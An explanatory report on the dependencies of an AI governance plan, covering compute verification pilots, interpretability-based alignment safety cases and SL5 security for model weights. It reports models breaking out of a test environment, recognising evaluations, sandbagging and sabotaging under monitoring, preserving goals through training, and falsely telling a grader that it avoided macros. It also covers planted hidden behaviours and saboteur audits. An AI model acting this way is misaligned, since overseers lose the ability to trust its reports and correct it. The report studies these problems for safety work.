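Researchers first called for ways to verify AI development a month before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Six years later, the work has reached the prototype stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two pilots. In one, Amodo is combining network taps with sample re-runs on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. In the other, the startup Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team controls the test plan there and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo's account contains no test results from either pilot.

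Lucid's arrangement is the more informative of the two because it combines the prototype and adversarial testing steps, and the company being tested cannot suppress the results. However, a rack holds a tiny fraction of the chips in a large data centre, and a team in a friendly research cluster has fewer resources than a national intelligence agency.

The verification field is still small. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on the subject in May 2026, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) puts attendance at just over 100 researchers and engineers. Topics ranged from zero-knowledge proofs to analogue sensors, so probably only a few people were working on any one part of the design.

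### Requests from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

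The statement came shortly after two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone without losing ground to less cautious rivals.

Nolan's report, published the next day, mentions no commitment from the government. It describes an administration that had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing advanced models under few clear rules. The administration has shown some signs of interest in talks with China. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security said on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast that, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said collaboration on safeguards was on the table, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices. Such talks could lead to a treaty, but they don't fund engineers to build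 and attack prototypes.

The AI Futures Project has since proposed a first step that companies could take without China. Under verified compute allocation disclosures, or VCAD, each company would regularly report how much of its computing power goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would check the figures. Eli Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that nearly every form of pacing short of switching off the chips needs these disclosures first.

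Whatever the rule, auditors need to know what a company's visible chips are doing and that there are no others. Suppose a government orders companies to wait six months before using a new model internally. Auditors would have to confirm that none of a company's internal chips were running the model, that the company wasn't renting chips elsewhere, and that it wasn't doing its research through a version of the model that was supposedly serving customers. A requirement to monitor every model sounds unrelated to computing power, but it would need the same checks, because a company could switch the monitoring off on chips the auditors had never seen.

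Lifland also thinks delaying large training runs is not enough. If researchers keep finding better methods during the delay, they build up a "software overhang", which could leak to rivals or cause a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumes. Slowing that research requires limiting the computing power it uses, for example to 10% of the company's total, and nobody can enforce the limit without audited figures.

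Lifland says the group has medium confidence in these arguments. The point about hidden chips seems sound, and it makes VCAD a hard dependency for most pacing schemes. It is less certain that the disclosures would be accurate enough, because someone has to decide what counts as safety research, and a company near its limit would have a strong incentive to apply that label too broadly. Cankaya expects that totals, such as the share of chips used for training, would not stop a determined state from cheating, so the tap design records individual pieces of work.

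Domestic audits are easier than treaty verification because, as MIRI notes, companies tend to be less hostile to their own government than rival states are to each other, and less willing to break the law. Auditors could therefore begin with company records and ordinary legal penalties while engineers develop equipment fit for a treaty. Inspectors would also get practice in sorting AI work into categories, which the treaty will require.

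### What governments can sign without the equipment

A treaty depends more on this technology the more AI work it permits, so a complete shutdown needs it least. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), an online writer who is not an expert, observes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and checking them with inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would allow the data centres to be turned back on. This treaty therefore has only a soft dependency on the technology, but every service those data centres provide would be lost while they were off.

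Plan A's opening pause, which stops training but lets existing models keep running, is harder to verify. Kimpson's results suggest that fairly simple sensors might be enough if inspectors can supervise the reference recordings. If a treaty permits some training and forbids the rest, the verification technology almost has to exist before the treaty does.

Nuclear negotiators faced a similar choice in 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. As Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

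The partial ban was still worth having, because open-air tests had been spreading radioactive fallout. But it did little to stop the development of new weapons, since both countries tested underground instead. An AI treaty that covered only large training runs could fail in the same way. Companies would move their efforts into software research, which would create Lifland's overhang.

Governments also signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 without a verification system, and it still lacks a standing one. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so inspectors would have to enter ordinary factories full of commercial secrets. Negotiators later tried to add inspections and failed, partly over confidentiality and export controls. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years, which Russia's president, Boris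 Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. By the test for a soft dependency, the weaker version, a treaty without verification, was possible but did not serve its purpose.

Like a missile silo, a large AI data centre is hard to hide because it is big, fixed and uses a lot of power. But like a fermenter, it has both permitted and forbidden uses. The same chips can serve customers during the day and train a forbidden model at night, and inspecting them closely enough to tell the difference could expose a company's most valuable secrets.

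The treaty that eliminated the superpowers' intermediate-range missiles is a more encouraging precedent. Inspectors at a Soviet missile factory used an X-ray machine to measure the diameter of missiles inside departing rail cars, which revealed whether a missile was a banned type but little else about its design. Fist told the Center for Humane Technology that people cite this machine as the key to the agreement. AI engineers have not yet found a measurement as simple as a missile's width, although electric current comes fairly close for distinguishing training from inference.

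Countries did not agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests until 1996. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that went into the treaty's monitoring system, which now has about 300 stations around the world. That lead time is discouraging for AI, but the group had no deadline and could not have finished much earlier, because there was no treaty to use its results until the Cold War ended.

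### Politics as the slow step

The test ban also supports an objection to this whole chain, that governments are slow to want a treaty and the equipment hardly matters. The numbers three and seven were political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept. In 1999, with the monitoring system well advanced, the US Senate still voted against ratifying the complete ban. Some of the people building AI verification concede part of this objection. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya writes that nations currently favour acceleration and that the possibility of verification is not expected to change this by itself.

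Slow politics is a reason to start developing verification equipment early. Suppose the equipment takes 24 months to develop and governments become willing to sign a treaty in month 36. If engineers start now, the treaty can begin in month 36. If they wait until governments are willing, it begins 24 months later, in month 60. If governments are willing in month 6, starting now brings the treaty forward by six months, from month 30 to month 24. The early work is wasted only if governments never agree, or if the equipment is out of date by the time they do.

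Verification systems could become obsolete. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* reports that the plan assumes about ten years before anyone could assemble large amounts of untrackable computing power. The plan also aims to track 98.5% of chips, which would leave 150,000 untracked if the world had ten million. Rules can become outdated sooner than equipment, because better algorithms make any fixed limit on training less effective. Some models also become more capable when given longer to think, which requires no new training run for inspectors to detect.

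Having verification equipment ready may also make governments more willing to sign a treaty. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that research done now can make later agreements more likely by reducing their cost and the security concerns they raise. This seems likely where the only alternative to the equipment is switching off data centres, since a government can accept a small cost more easily than a ruinous one. It is less likely to persuade a government that thinks it is ahead in AI.

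Daley mainly argues that better technology can make agreement harder. Governments restrict what inspectors can see because they fear spying. The restrictions leave doubt about whether the other side is complying, and domestic opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which renews the fear of spying. Progress in AI speeds up this cycle because software that can find a forbidden training run in a set of records can also find other secrets there. A government also has to consider what a rival might learn from the same records using software developed ten years later.

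Cankaya's design addresses some of this. The original data never leave the operator's building, and the operator can see everything that does leave. But the sealed cluster handles model weights and customers' data on computers the rival government chose, and the draft acknowledges that a leak of even a few bits could matter. Each deliberate wrong answer from a computer could send the inspectors one bit, so the governments would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. Daley considers it unproven that any system can keep evidence of compliance separate from secrets when the adversary is a state.

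Because of this cycle, a step marked as finished on a chart can reopen. If critics in the treaty example demanded a more sensitive device after the tests, engineers would have to repeat 18 months of design and testing, and the treaty would come into operation at month 51 instead of month 33. A second demand would delay it to month 69, and extra manufacturing capacity would not recover the lost time.

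Daley recommends that the two countries' experts test equipment together before treaty positions become fixed, in short rounds that might begin unofficially. They would agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating to test for, and afterward publish how much uncertainty remained. Opponents could still call the result inadequate, but they would have to address a measured detection rate. Engineers would also learn what standard they had to meet before they finished building to a different one. Lucid's red team already works roughly this way within one cluster. Doing the same exercise with Chinese engineers would require political permission, though far less than a treaty would.

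## Interpretability before alignment-based safety cases

Working verification equipment could confirm which model a data centre was running and whether a treaty allowed it, but not whether the model was safe. Someone also has to explain why Plan A's eventual superintelligence should be trusted, in a form that a sceptical official can check. The usual proposal is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. Several AI companies have committed to writing safety cases or similar documents for future models.

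### How a safety case is built

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "this AI agent will not cause unacceptable harm inside this data centre". An argument breaks the claim into smaller ones and explains why it follows if they are all true. The writers repeat this until they can support each claim directly with evidence, such as a test result or a mathematical proof. A reviewer can then object to a specific step, either because the evidence is poor or because it is sound but doesn't establish the claim it is meant to support.

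*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers an agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research by reporting false results. The paper splits its top claim into four: training has made the agent good at the debate game, an agent that is good at the game is mostly honest, the agent will stay honest in use, and the setting can tolerate its remaining errors. Where a smaller claim has no evidence yet, its box in the paper's diagram is left empty. For a planner, each empty box is an unfinished step, usually with no estimate of how long it will take.

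The simplest safety cases argue that a model is too weak to do the harm in question. UK AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* shows how to do this for offensive cyber abilities. These arguments stop working as models improve. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so nobody can now argue that it lacks offensive cyber abilities. A company can also argue that it confines and watches a model so closely that the model could not do serious harm even if it tried.

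An alignment-based safety case depends on the model having good aims. A company needs one when a model could cause a catastrophe but people want it to do work that close confinement would prevent. The evidence can come from how the company trained the model, how the model behaves, or what happens inside it.

### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

Behaviour is the easiest of these to observe, but a model with bad aims has a reason to behave well during a test. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared relying on outward behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists.

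Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise the test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers think there is a 10% chance that their model has dangerous aims. A safe model always passes their test, and a dangerous one fails 80% of the time if it does not realise it is being tested. If the model never recognises tests, one pass lowers the chance of dangerous aims from 10% to about 2%. If a dangerous model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, one pass lowers the chance only to about 9%, and the developers need about 20 passes to reach 2%. That figure assumes that the model's chance of recognising each test is independent of the others. If it recognises every test of a certain type, more tests of that type provide no further evidence.

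Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 2025 and found that the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Researchers compared its internal activity on two contrasting prompts to find the activity associated with being in a test. When they suppressed that activity, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Some of the 8% may be a side effect of the intervention rather than what the model would do in real use, but a safety case that relied on the original 0% would still have been badly wrong.

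GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows the problem getting worse. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written working a model produces before answering, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI has mostly seen this behaviour when testers asked for it, and found no sign of hidden messages in the written reasoning.

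The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, recorded more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Astra, said the model recognised evaluations so often that its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", according to Transformer, a publication on AI.

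Behavior during training may be unreliable evidence too. In October 2026 Apollo reported that another model, GLM-5.3, occasionally reasons without prompting about how its actions during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. If a model behaves well in training to avoid being changed, its good behavior is weak evidence about its aims.

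OpenAI now requires models of Astra's class to pass alignment evaluations before most staff can use them as coding agents. This is sensible, but it provides less protection as models get better at recognising evaluations. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

### Five steps from a method to a reviewed case

Interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings, is the obvious candidate. Before an alignment-based case can rest on it, the work has to pass through five steps:

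1. Researchers find methods that pick out the internal structure related to a model's aims.
2. They validate the methods on models in which colleagues have planted known flaws.
3. They examine enough of a frontier model to be confident that they have missed nothing important.
4. The company writes the case.
5. Outside reviewers try to break it.

Most of these steps depend on earlier ones for evidence. A clean scan is weak evidence until researchers know how often the scanner misses something, so validation has to come before coverage. The company has to repeat the last three steps for each new model, because a safety case covers one system in one use. A treaty device can stay in a data centre for years, but these steps have to fit between each model's training and its release.

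### Looking inside

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or fragment of a word). For several years, the leading tool for interpreting activations was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a few "features" that each ideally represent one concept. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hesitation. Researchers have also traced how features combine. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a "Texas" feature before answering "Austin".

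Anthropic's newer method produces ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn an activation into a short passage of text, and the other learns to turn the text back into the activation. Training rewards the pair for recovering the original numbers, since a passage that allows this presumably contains much of what the numbers encode. The score is:

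1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations)

A score of 0 means the text was no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 means perfect recovery. The versions in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied it to 16 sets of tests, sampling 50 tokens from each response and flagging the response if the text the method produced for any of those tokens mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of responses on ten of the 16 sets. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced any suspicion. Rewriting test questions to look more realistic tended to lower the rate, as it should if the method detects real suspicion. The rates can be used to compare tests, but a rate of 20% does not mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test.

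Another example comes from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model was told to complete a task without macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. There was nothing unusual in its written reasoning, but the translated activations contained a description of a trick to mislead the grader.

These translations also contain invented details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the method named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. General themes are more reliable than details, as are claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the translations to suggest explanations, which they check by other means. A safety case would have to cite the results of those checks.

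### Finding flaws that somebody planted

Researchers have no complete list of a real model's flaws to check their findings against, so they plant a flaw themselves. One team trains it into a model, and a second team tries to find it without being told what it is. In an exercise at Anthropic in 2025, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, some of them with help from interpretability tools.

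Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour by training some versions on example conversations and others on documents that described the behaviour. They then trained each version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An AI investigator questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

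With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%, and it did not look inside the model at all. It used a second AI to write many varied openings of documents and let the target model continue them. Tools that examined or altered the model's internals helped mainly on the easiest targets:

| How the researchers planted the flaw | Training against confession | Average change in success from internal tools |
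|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Weaker | Up 6.7 percentage points |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Roughly none |
| Documents describing it | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

On the hardest targets, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A dangerous model would presumably resemble the hard targets more than the easy ones.

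Sometimes the tools found the right evidence but the investigator failed to use it. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. The sparse autoencoder picked out features for competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A method that works in the laboratory therefore needs further development before an auditor can rely on it, and a chart that links discovery directly to the safety case omits this work.

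The investigator in this exercise was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might make better use of the tools. But planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that develop during ordinary training, because planting one changes a small and fairly readable part of the model.

Anthropic's natural language method came out three months later and did better on a different target, the 2025 model with the hidden objective. That model had learned to exploit 47 supposed errors in the system that graded it, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an AI auditor using the method could identify the root cause without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. This is the strongest evidence so far that looking inside a model can reveal things its developers did not know to look for, though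 it comes from a single model.

The audit with the best score in a blind exercise relied mainly on behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. Using the agent's results, a human auditor then classified all five models correctly within two hours and put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur.

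The agent alone caught only one of the three. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements of their intent, but lost that evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of conversations. The saboteurs had also not been trained to hide or to recognise tests. A saboteur with that training might have behaved perfectly for the whole two hours. Models that hide their abilities are already harder to catch. Sheshadri and colleagues report that when two teams at UK AISI played a similar game with models that deliberately underperformed, the team looking for those models could not identify them from their behaviour alone.

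### Covering a whole model

An auditor can show that a model is flawed by finding one flaw, but to support a claim that it has no dangerous aims, the auditor has to know how much of the model the search covered. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet were at most 3% of the total.

Natural language autoencoders can translate any activation at the layer where researchers train them, but the translations are incomplete. A score of 0.6 to 0.8 means that the text omits 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations. Nobody knows whether the missing part is noise or contains something an auditor needs.

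The choice of layer also matters. In the model with the hidden objective, a translator trained on a layer just before the midpoint produced descriptions of the underlying flaw, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through produced descriptions of only particular symptoms. An auditor who had chosen only the later layer would have missed the main finding.

Sampling creates another gap. In a scenario that gave Opus 4.6 the opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test, yet the internal measure flagged fewer responses than a simple reading did. The 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage in a response thousands of tokens long. By the formula that gave inspectors' chances of finding a false record, 50 random tokens miss a passage that occupies 1% of a response about 60% of the time. Checking more tokens would fix this but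 would take more computation. However, the measure found no sign of suspicion even in tokens right beside the admission, and more sampling does not explain why.

### The written case and outside review

Writing the safety case is probably the shortest step if the evidence exists. In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues published what they described as the first detailed sketch of an alignment argument, but they did not think anyone could yet make a strong case from it.

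Outside review takes longer, as METR's months-long assessment of four AI companies showed. Reviewers of an interpretability-based case would also need more access than METR had, because they cannot check a claim about a model's activations just by chatting with it. Companies will hesitate to grant that access until they can do so without exposing the model to theft.

Apollo's reviewers found that the tests of GPT-6 Astra could not support a conclusion either way about whether the model was dangerous. In a safety case, that finding would send the company back to the first or second step. A plan that allows time for only one round of review therefore depends on the reviewers approving the first time.

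### Anthropic's 2027 target

In his essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would become a true "MRI for AI" that could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models.

The essay also said that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Five to ten years from April 2025 is 2030 to 2035, so a scanner on that schedule would arrive roughly two to seven years after the end of 2027. Amodei hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, part of which they could spend on interpretability. Even the whole lead would not cover the gap unless the research went faster than his bet or AI progressed more slowly than he feared.

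As of December 2026, just before the target year, the results fall well short of reliably detecting most problems. The best tool on AuditBench found 58% of planted flaws when allowed ten guesses each, and it was not an interpretability tool. Still, interpretability has progressed considerably since the essay. In April 2025, researchers mainly tried it out in exercises. By 2026, Anthropic was using it to audit its most advanced models before release, and it revealed suspicions and deceptions that the models had not stated. Interpretability is already useful for finding problems, but it is much further from showing that a model has none.

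### Whether a case can do without it

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and helped found the field, doubts that this last gap will ever close. He told Wiblin in 2025 that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead, and that he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking.

Interpretability tools make errors that show no sign of disappearing, and without known correct answers to check against, researchers cannot tell how much those errors matter. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy rules and half-learned habits alongside the parts that people can read, so someone would have to decide whether understanding 90% of a model was enough, or 99.99%. A sufficiently capable model might also learn to arrange its internal workings so that the tools misread them. Anyone who rejects behavioural tests because a clever model could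 fool them may therefore have to reject interpretability for the same reason.

If this view is right and a safety case requires roughly a 99.9% chance of preventing catastrophe, then the coverage step cannot be given a duration, and the chain cannot be given a finish date. More money or an earlier start would not change that. But the view is a forecast about research by humans, and large numbers of capable AIs doing research might prove it wrong.

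Interpretability could still contribute to a safety case alongside other evidence. UK AISI's alignment team expects to combine theoretical guarantees with evidence from behaviour and from model internals. How much this helps depends on whether the methods miss different flaws. Two checks that each miss 40% of flaws together miss 16% if their misses are independent, but 40% if they miss the same flaws. A model that hides its flaws from both kinds of check would produce the second result.

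Google DeepMind's team has changed its work accordingly. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and concluded that the reconstruction error it had been measuring did not show what the tools could do. The team now chooses problems it considers to be on the critical path to safe AI, picks a task on today's models that will show whether a method works, and tries the simplest method first. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites the Sonnet 4.5 audit, in which a simple comparison of prompts worked better than more complex methods.

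This approach skips the coverage step, which makes the chain much shorter, but only for some decisions. The Sonnet 4.5 researchers understood very little of the model but still learned enough to reject a clean test result. Partial understanding can give a company good reason to stop, but going ahead requires evidence that nothing serious remains undiscovered. Plan A's gates require this stronger evidence.

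Debate is a more direct attempt to avoid the dependency. In the safety case Buhl and colleagues sketch, two AIs argue over a question, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning AI. If an honest debater can always expose a dishonest one, training should push both towards honesty. The company would then base its argument on how it trained the model and would not have to identify the model's aims from its internals.

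Such a case requires proof that a debater cannot win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard for either side to find, and judges without biases that a debater could exploit. The company also has to show that the AIs did not hold back winning strategies during training to keep training from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to show this, and they strongly expect to need new techniques for examining the model's internals. The dependency on interpretability therefore returns, but researchers would have to answer one fairly precise question instead of searching for every possible bad aim. That could shorten the chain of dependencies, though the proofs and the work on judges add new steps that have no dates.

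The sketch also relies on a forgiving setting. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, after which the company resets everything, and training continues throughout its use. If the training objective is right, the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned agent grows no faster than:

*ρ* × *k* × √*T*

*ρ* is the largest loss a single decision can cause, *k* is the delay before retraining, and *T* is the total number of decisions. Making a hundred times as many decisions raises this limit only tenfold, so the average loss per decision falls. The guarantee is worthless if a single decision can cause a catastrophe, because there may be no chance to retrain afterwards. For work with that risk, the company would need assurance that the model is not faking good behaviour, a claim Buhl and colleagues consider much harder to defend.

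By the test used for Plan A, the safety case's dependency on interpretability is therefore soft for a research agent in a sealed building, where a weaker case might be enough, but close to hard for an AI that can act in the world and do irreversible damage.

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the sketch and was formerly UK AISI's chief scientist, told Reed (2026) in June that the companies plan to combine training models to have good character, having models help supervise one another, and monitoring them closely. Irving thinks this could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will, a doubt that applies to every route. All the evidence comes from models below superintelligence, and Irving expects a marked change once models surpass the people supervising them.

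Irving has seen a small example of training failing to carry over to a new task. Around 2022, a DeepMind team trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without racist remarks. The team then taught it to write poetry, and it readily wrote racist poems. The team could correct Sparrow and try again, but developers might not get a second attempt with a superintelligence.

On this view, a company could complete all five steps for a human-level model and still have little evidence about its successor. Irving expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, or mid-2028 to mid-2029. If Amodei's scanner took five years, it would arrive about one to two years after that. Irving also allows that progress could take 10 to 20 years, in which case even a ten-year effort would finish with about a year of float.

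Irving's new organisation, Resolution, is working on mathematical models and small experiments meant to reproduce the conditions that arise when AI exceeds human level. This work might show that one family of training methods holds up under those conditions and another fails. Proof that a method fails would also help planners, who could then stop counting on it and move its researchers to another.

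## Secure facilities before sensitive research

Plan A cannot use expert-level AIs for alignment work, and outside reviewers cannot have access to a model's internals, until there is a facility that can keep out the world's best-equipped spies. For Plan A, the facility must also contain an AI that may be trying to escape.

### Five levels, five attackers

Most discussion of secure facilities uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organisation RAND. The study lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop. The table follows the summary in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

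| Level | What it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the world's leading cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the same agencies |

Even SL5 does not guarantee security. Its definition requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system would stop most of the operations it is meant to defend against. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) describes the attacker as equivalent to 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge and spend years on the operation, with up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades.

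Each security level is defined by the attackers a site can withstand, so a site's level can fall even if nothing at the site changes. If criminals get tools that only states had last year, a site that met SL3 then may not meet it now.

### What a thief would gain

A model's weights result from everything its developer spent on chips, data and research. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only enough chips to run the model and knowledge of its basic design, which may be possible to work out from the weights. Lisa Thiergart, who helps lead the group behind the SL5 standard, pointed out in the talk *Security* that a thief can also remove the safety training (Thiergart, 2025).

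In a transition plan, the main loss from a stolen model is time, such as the lead over China that Amodei hoped to use partly for interpretability. If spies copied the leading model on the day its developer paused, most of that lead would disappear immediately, and the rival could get ahead during the pause.

Stolen methods can be worth as much as stolen weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole two years of unpublished methods would get eight times as much out of the same chips. Methods are also easier to steal, because the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while a method may fit in a few lines of code or a short conversation. Thiergart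 mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design.

Most AI work does not need SL5. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard mainly for a company that is close to fully automating its own AI research. OpenAI expects to do this by 2028. When a company is that close, its best models are more valuable for doing research than as products, and whoever steals one can use it to build the next one. Some safety research also needs SL5, because experiments on a powerful model suspected of having bad aims require a working copy of that model.

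A rival that has caught up has less to steal but still has reason to attack. Thiergart argues that the incentive for sabotage rises steeply when two countries are equally advanced, since nobody knows whether the victim of a well-timed attack could recover in days, in months, or at all.

### Why the SL5 standard begins with the slow items

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit project founded in March 2025. Its technical side has about 100 members, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The task force wants American AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. As a first step, it published a preliminary draft of the standard in March 2026.

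Six months is enough only if the slow work is already done. A company can write a new access policy in the month it needs one, but it cannot build a shielded facility or redesign a chip that quickly. The first version therefore covers only what companies must plan years ahead: construction, hardware and the organisation needed to vet and monitor staff. Thiergart and colleagues say that keeping the 2028 or 2029 option open "requires starting now" because nobody can add these things at short notice. On a chart, this is a long preparation chain followed by a short activation step.

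One group of controls restricts how fast data can leave. The whole network has no connection to the outside world. Inside it, smaller "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models, and hardware limits the rate at which anything can flow out of them. The time needed to steal a model is then at least:

size of the weights ÷ permitted rate

Over a one-gigabit connection, a thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about four and a half hours. If outgoing data were limited to ten kilobytes a second, the same theft would take more than six years, even if nobody noticed it. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set a figure for the limit, and choosing one will be hard because 10,000 AI researchers sharing ten kilobytes a second inside the enclave could each send out only roughly one word every six seconds. To stay within the limit, the company could discard the models' written reasoning and send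 out only conclusions, or move more of the work inside. The limit does little to protect methods, since a few lines of code would get through in under a second.

The standard's requirements for rooms draw on ICD 705, the rules US intelligence agencies follow when building rooms for classified information. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproofed enclosure, with no windows wherever safety codes allow. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors that prevent anyone from following another person in. Phones and wireless devices stay outside. Electronic equipment leaks faint radio signals that a spy can read, so builders add radio shielding and filter the power supply. Racks that hold the most sensitive models get their own shielded enclosures, which must cut the power of escaping signals by a factor of ten billion.

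The AI chips need changes too, because an attacker who takes control of a server can often read the memory of the chips attached to it. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that can refuse the server access, encrypt everything they send to one another, run only approved code and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do part of this, but they rely on the server's main processor for some protections, and commercial designs generally do not try to withstand physical attack. Designers have to include these features before a chip's design goes to the factory, so a company that asks for them after the chips go on sale has to wait for a later generation.

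Finally, the standard sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the top level may enter the secure rooms unescorted, and even they may not be there alone. They go through interviews, reference checks and close monitoring, and the company screens them again every 13 months. Private employers cannot get all the information that government background investigators can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough. If it cannot, the chain gains another legal dependency, because Congress or an agency would have to authorise the government's help.

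### How long the work takes

The equipment needed to power a new site is slow to arrive. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Factory, Not the Queue* (2026), which draws on reporting by pv magazine USA, puts the wait for transformers, cables and switchgear at 12 to 24 months or longer. *Supply chain*, by the construction consultancy Linesight, finds that equipment with long lead times now accounts for 35% to 40% of capital spending on high-tech industrial projects, and that the critical path often depends as much on suppliers' factories as on the building site.

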